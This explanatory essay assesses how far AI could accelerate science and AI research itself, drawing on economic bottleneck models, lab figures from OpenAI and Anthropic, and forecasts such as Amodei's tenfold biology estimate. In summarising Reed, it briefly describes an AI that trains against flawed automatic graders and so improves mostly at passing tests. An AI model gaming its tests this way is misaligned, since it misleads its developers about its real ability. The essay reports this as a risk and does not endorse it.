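Some sceptics of a rapid acceleration apply an estimate from manufacturing to AI research. One study of American factories put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. With α = 0.5, that would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace, however many highly capable machines worked on it. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

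Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. Economists typically estimate these elasticities from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, but the forecasts involve factors of a thousand or a million. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers of the same kind, whereas cleverer or faster workers might be less limited by their equipment. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

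Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because people eventually invent methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful. A factory might take decades to adapt in this way, but Forethought thinks fast machines could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

Compute also limits AI research only indirectly, through the number of experiments it allows. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought points out that the world's capacity for experiments near the size of the largest models has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. Algorithms kept improving over that period, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments near that size count.

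This last argument is strong for AI research, but it doesn't carry over well to other sciences. Better software doesn't make mice age faster or reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs. Reorganising a laboratory also involves moving equipment, ordering parts and training people, so it would probably take longer than a few weeks. The long-run elasticity might still be high in these fields, but it would take longer to reach.

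Forethought also argues that ceilings below 10, and probably those below 30, are implausible for AI research. It bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as running smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early. Its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and it considers the difference fairly unimportant early in an acceleration. This is true up to about a hundred times today's reasoning, where ρ = −0.2 gives a pace of 6 and ρ = 0 gives a pace of 10. At a thousand times, the pace with ρ = 0 is three times the pace with ρ = −0.2.

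### Weak links

Charles Jones also argues that production usually involves many steps that all have to go right, so output depends most on the "weak links", the steps that people do worst or find hardest to improve. Improving the other steps makes the weak links relatively more important.

Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length, done one after another. Making five of them instantaneous only doubles the pace. With eight, the project becomes five times as fast, and with nine, ten times. Doubling the speed of the last step would then add more to the pace than automating the other nine did. A field could therefore automate most of its work and speed up only modestly, then accelerate sharply when AI takes over one of the last few steps.

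*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model of AI research around this idea. In the model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect raises the maximum speed-up. In the example with ten steps, halving the time of the one remaining step would raise the speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. But the model covers only tasks in which machine thinking might replace human thinking, and it explicitly leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

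Researchers can sometimes avoid a weak link. Forethought argues that AI developers have many possible routes to better systems, including small experiments, better tools and new training data, and need only one to work. The same is often true in other fields. A battery team that can't synthesise one crystal can try another. But some steps are common to every route. Whichever crystal the team chooses, someone will have to check that the battery lasts a thousand charges.

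### DeBardeleben's four scarcities

DeBardeleben argues that when reasoning is abundant, four other things become scarce and limit research: selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion". His search for a material that can survive an extreme environment uses all four.

| Scarcity | Where it arises in the search | How far better reasoning could relieve it |
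|---|---|---|
| Selection | Reducing ten thousand candidates to forty, and forty to six | A long way |
| Physical access | Making six materials, with instrument time for two | By needing fewer tests or helping to build more equipment |
| Validation | Deciding whether the measurements show that a material works | Partly, unless the decision needs new measurements |
| Institutional choice | Choosing between the most informative candidate and the most urgently needed one | By giving advice, though someone else has the authority to decide |

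DeBardeleben raises the serious objection to his own list that selection and validation both involve reasoning, so the same machines should make them easier too. He replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy of an institution. This reply is convincing for physical access and institutional choice, but he concedes much of the objection about selection and validation.

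Choosing candidates well matters mainly because experiments are scarce. If the laboratory could easily test all ten thousand candidates, nobody would need to choose well. Suppose instead that it can test only two, and that two of the forty materials that pass the simulations would work. Picking two of the forty at random would give about a 10% chance of finding at least one that works. If a better reasoner could narrow the forty to ten without losing the good ones, the chance would rise to 38%. A perfect reasoner would find both with the same equipment.

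In 2026, AI systems were still poor at this kind of choice. DeBardeleben cites a test in which they ranked published hypotheses. The best method beat asking a language model to judge, but it was far from reliable. He also describes a system that generated ideas by linking concepts, in up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer moving further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links between them. More capable systems might do better at both tasks. But at some point a reasoner may learn more from a measurement than from another round of thought, and it has to recognise when it has reached that point.

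Laboratories that choose candidates one at a time can also end up with projects that all look promising but rest on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben therefore wants them to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the ideas behind the rest of the programme. Using several AI models might help, although models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

Some validation is reasoning, such as checking a calculation or tracing a claim back to its data, and machines could do most of it. But when the existing evidence fits two explanations equally well, validation requires another experiment and is limited by physical access.

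Institutional choice is different because evidence can't fully settle it. A ranking rule has to weigh information against urgency and risk, and somebody has to choose the weights. DeBardeleben also argues that present AI systems can't be held accountable for a dangerous experiment, however well they behave, because they don't face consequences as a person or institution would. Institutions largely control how much time this adds. He suggests letting AI agents run low-risk experiments on their own and giving them more freedom as evidence of their reliability accumulates.

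### AI research as a test case

AI research is one place to observe these limits, because AI systems already do much of it and AI companies have begun to publish figures. The field should be able to speed up relatively easily, because its experiments run on computers and nobody has to wait for cells to grow.

Reasoning has become more plentiful at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In May, the agents had still run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though part of the increase may be because the company had far more compute by then.

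People were still doing some of the difficult parts. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

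In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model as a safety measure, and within a week the compute used for reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the freed compute for other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. Their response showed how valuable compute already was, since more of the chips would presumably have stood idle if a shortage of ideas had been holding back their research.

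Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

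They are weaker evidence about the size of the speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true figure could be higher. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

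That could be consistent with a survey earlier in the year, in which Anthropic's own staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If people's work accounts for half of what sets the pace and compute for the other half, a fourfold gain in people's productivity makes research 1.6 times as fast. The overall speed-up stays below a factor of two as long as people's work accounts for less than two thirds.

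The fourfold figure is also probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the use of such surveys in an earlier Anthropic report. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has found that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, though people's ability to judge their own speed may not have.

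### When code review becomes the bottleneck

Software development has the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Human review of that code then became the new constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law in *When AI builds itself*, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

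Counting lines of code can greatly exaggerate progress. Suppose that writing code takes half the time needed to release a program, and testing, design, review and deciding what to build take the other half. Making coding eight times as fast would make releases only about 1.8 times as frequent.

Even if software were released more often, people wouldn't necessarily use more of it. The new programs might be worse, or people might already have most of the software they want. Science could have a similar problem if machines produced many more papers without answering many more of the questions people care about.

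### When AI research speeds itself up

Unlike other fields, AI research produces better reasoning, which can be used directly in further AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback loop would be strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips.

Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score for a model's capability. Past trends suggest that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For progress to keep accelerating, those 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by at least another 1%, so one full point would have to raise it by at least about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

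The actual effect seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, research productivity rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A rise of 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

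A loop this weak still adds to progress. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.34%, and so on. Together, these gains add up to about 2.4%. Above the 15% threshold, each gain would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents, so outsiders can't measure the loop directly.

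Even a loop that crossed the threshold could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only the first. As the first becomes more efficient, the second takes up nearly all the compute, and improving the first any further saves little. Other improvements have a natural limit, as when a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", each lasting until another part of the process becomes the bottleneck.

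A slower feedback loop also runs through the wider economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the ceilings for AI research have been rising quickly. Few other sciences can expand their equipment that fast. The loop could eventually help them too if the money also paid for laboratories and robots, but these take time to build.

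Self-sustaining acceleration might also be limited to tasks that computers can check, since machines learn those most easily. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues expect breakthroughs in long-standing mathematical problems and computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

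## Forecasts of how much faster science would go

Forecasts of the speed-up range from about 1.4 times in commercial aviation to 30 times or more across technology as a whole. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about how many experiments reasoning can replace and how many of the remaining ones must be done in sequence.

### Decades of biology in a few years

In the best-known forecast, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicts that biology and medicine would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. That is about ten times the usual pace. He lists five things that would limit research once intelligence is plentiful:

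- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals, in his words as quoted in IP Carrier's *What Would Artificial General Intelligence be Capable of Doing?* (2024), "run at a fixed speed".
- Data may be missing, and then more intelligence doesn't help.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even the best AI to predict much better than people do now.
- People impose limits through laws, ethics and habits.
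- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

He expects AI to find ways around most of these in time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

Amodei bases his tenfold figure on a count of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many began as small projects that nobody had thought promising. Most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

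He also argues that many discoveries came years later than they could have, but his main example is weaker than it looks. He writes that people had known about CRISPR since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Biologists noticed the repeating DNA pattern in 1987, but they did not report until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats match viral DNA. They could see the match because others had sequenced those viruses by then. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that CRISPR is an immune system, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Cleverer biologists might have saved several of those years, but probably not all 25.

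Estimating progress from the rate of discoveries also requires an assumption. If major discoveries drove half of progress and came ten times as often, while the other half continued at its current rate, biology would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. Amodei gets the full factor of ten because he thinks everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries.

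He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so he doesn't expect trials to invalidate the forecast. A drug with five times the effect needs one twenty-fifth as many patients, by the formula for trial size. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. He allows about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once and a few tries at each.

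That seems reasonable for infections, where results come quickly, but much less so for ageing. *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace,'* (Losey, 2024) reproduces the seven medical advances Amodei predicts, which include doubling the human lifespan to about 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might not know within the ten years whether this had happened.

### Two forecasters who agree about the AI

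Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast. His objection is to the short timescale, because he thinks experiments and new equipment have to go through a certain number of rounds, each with an unavoidable delay. But he thinks a great many projects could go through their rounds in parallel.

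A calculation shows how much depends on those rounds. Anna and Ben are forecasting how long AI would take to do a century's worth of biology. Both expect it to work 1,000 times as fast on any work that doesn't have to wait. Anna thinks one year of the century consists of steps that must happen one after another at their natural speed, and Ben thinks 11 years do.

Anna: 1 + 99/1,000 ≈ 1.1 years

Ben: 11 + 89/1,000 ≈ 11.1 years

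Ben's answer is ten times Anna's. If the AI worked 2,000 times as fast, the answers would be 1.05 and 11.04 years, so learning more about the AI's speed would hardly narrow the gap. They would need to know how much of biology must happen in sequence, which nobody has measured for the field as a whole. Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed 8% (three months out of 36) for their hypothetical biomedical project, which is closer to Ben's 11% than to Anna's 1%.

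### Whether a much cleverer machine would need fewer rounds

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and some critics think he underestimates what even smarter AI could do. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that his forecasts make more sense if he expects little extra from AI far beyond human genius. It suggests that such an AI could get around obstacles that look fundamental to people, and might develop advanced nanotechnology in less than a couple of decades. Commenters added that people differ widely in ability even though every human brain runs on about 20 watts, so more intelligence would probably keep helping far beyond the human level.

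A commenter quoted an interview in which Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that intelligence has diminishing returns. More intelligence keeps helping in chess and Go, he said, but in biology somebody has to try things out and get medicines past regulators. In his essay, he also expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the same limits will make this matter less than people imagine.

Another commenter suggested that experiments mostly save computing, since the known laws of physics are short enough to fit on a postcard. Someone replied that a machine that could derive biology from physics would still need to know what a dog is.

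The critics are right that Amodei hasn't shown that ability beyond genius adds little. His sense of how many rounds of experiments research needs comes from watching people do it, and someone better at designing experiments could learn more from each round. But even the best designer needs some minimum number of rounds, just as no strategy for the twelve-coin puzzle can guarantee finding the odd coin in fewer than three weighings. No one knows how far today's biologists are above the minimum for their own problems.

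Amodei's forecast is also restrained partly because of what he wants to happen. He told Douthat that AI that didn't have to care about people could go to Mars and build its own society, but that AI meant to improve human society can do so only at a limited rate. In a footnote to the essay, he describes his forecast as probably close to the fastest change society could absorb without extreme turbulence. So the tenfold figure is partly a guess about what people would accept, and a larger speedup might be physically possible.

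### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast that technology in general will make a century of progress in a decade. They base this on the supply of research effort rather than on discoveries. Forethought, which published the paper, estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even if improvements slowed to half their rate, this labour could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

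The forecast doesn't require AI to improve itself. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, very rapid progress would follow even if computing power soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, an essay that defends the forecast, cites a conservative case in which research capability grows fivefold a year. After ten years, it would be about ten million times as large, enough for over 300 years of progress at current rates.

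A rough calculation shows why these forecasts are so high. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research effort had grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, while the economy's productivity growth had not sped up. If steady progress takes 4% more effort each year, effort must grow about 50-fold over a century (1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50). If effort instead grew fivefold a year, that increase, and the century of progress it supports, would take about two and a half years.

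But laboratories grew along with the number of human researchers, whereas a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would not bring a matching increase in equipment. If equipment stayed the same and reasoning had half the weight in the constant-elasticity formula, making science even ten times faster would require an elasticity of substitution between the two above about 0.77.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" as well as a technological one, so equipment need not stay the same. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* describes software and fields such as mathematics speeding up first, with the resulting inventions then leading to better robots. Until then, AI would make the best use of scarce physical labour and supplement it with simulations, although much of biology cannot yet be simulated.

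Technology also has to be built before people can use it, which limits how much AI could speed it up. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce the atomic bombs of 1945. At ten times the pace, it would have taken less than four months, including the time to build its enormous uranium and plutonium plants. A discussion at Understanding AI makes the same point about rockets. A million fast AIs could design one much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

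### Practice in the real world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI would outperform people in every field soon after it takes over AI research. He argues that getting good at most tasks takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data to provide it. Most writing about a task describes it or gives advice, but doesn't record the steps someone took to do it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. Reed compares training on descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

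Reed answers two objections. He points out that being able to learn from far fewer examples doesn't help an AI when there are none. He also thinks an AI that practised in simulations couldn't tell whether it was improving at the real task. He mentions a coding test on which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that kept training against such tests might appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at tests. His title refers to this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

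Reed adds that some data don't exist until people react to something real, such as a product or a candidate for office. He also doesn't think an isolated AI could first perfect a way of learning on the job, because it would need varied real problems to test the method on. He concludes that AI will have to learn most fields through slow and expensive use in the economy, though he calls his claim about the missing data partly a guess.

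Reed's argument is stronger for business and politics than for natural science. Studying cells doesn't require a market to reveal anyone's preferences, and an AI can practice in a laboratory without selling anything. The problem mostly doesn't arise in mathematics, since Lean can check a proof without any contact with the outside world. Laboratory work falls between business and mathematics, because scientists leave many failed attempts and practical tricks out of their papers. An AI might need a few years of laboratory work, through robots or human assistants, to learn these. If AI already outperformed scientists, as this question assumes, it would presumably have had much of that practice. Reed's argument therefore bears more on when rapid progress would start than on how fast it would go.

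### What researchers expect

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of such machines existing. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50%.

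The respondents were experts on AI rather than on cells or aircraft, and they answered years before ChatGPT. Two years is also a short time, so someone who agreed with Amodei could have given a low figure. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed biomedical researchers, who knew more about experiments, and most of them thought the assumed speed-ups were too high. Neither survey asked what share of the work has to happen in sequence, which would have been more useful for comparing forecasts.

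### The forecasts side by side

The table lists mathematics and computer-based research first, then laboratory science, then technology in use. Reed's view is last because it covers almost everything except coding.

| Forecast | Field | Speed-up | Assumed limiting input | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duraisamy | Pure mathematics | Up to 10 times | The tenth of the work that AI can't take over | The whole field moving 20 times as fast for several years |
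| Forethought's note on compute | AI research | A ceiling above 10, probably above 30 | Compute for experiments | Pace levelling off at a few times today's, despite vastly more AI labour |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | About 10 times | Rounds of experiments and equipment design | No rise in major new techniques several years after powerful AI arrives |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues | One biomedical project | 10 times | Biological processes | Similar projects still taking well over a year with such AI |
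| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology in general | 10 times or more | Research effort, then industrial capacity | Research effort growing a thousandfold with little new technology |
| Duraisamy | Commercial aviation | About 1.4 times | Building, testing, certification and replacing fleets | New kinds of airliner entering service several times as fast |
| Reed | Most fields outside coding | No figure | Practice through real use | An AI excelling at real work in a field it had never practised |

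The three tenfold forecasts for laboratory science and technology are less alike than they seem, because each starts from something different. Hebenstreit and colleagues start from a single project with a fixed biological delay, Amodei from the number of discoveries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse from the growth of effort. If biological delays turned out to be twice as long as expected, Hebenstreit and colleagues' forecast would fall by nearly half, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's wouldn't change, because their calculation doesn't include those delays.

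### What 2026 has tested

Most of these forecasts start from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could still be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* also reports that he expects it in just a few years. The decade of fast biology he forecast has therefore not begun, so the slow drug trials of 2026 are not evidence against his forecast.

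Mathematics offers the clearest early test. By the start of September, people and machines had solved 565 of the problems in Thomas Bloom's Erdős catalogue, or about six a year since the early 1930s. In the next two months they solved another 17 from his harder list, a rate of roughly 100 a year. That is about 17 times the earlier average and above Duraisamy's tenfold limit. But the faster rate covers only two months, and solving listed problems is only part of mathematics. A few more years at that rate would be much stronger evidence.

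The year also provided a partial test of the growth in effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on. At OpenAI, the hours worked by AI agents more than tripled relative to the human total between May and mid-August. Growing twentyfold in a year means doubling roughly every three months, so the agents' hours grew faster than that, although hours don't measure the quality of the work. Research has not sped up to match. In August, Anthropic still didn't believe AI had doubled the pace of its research.
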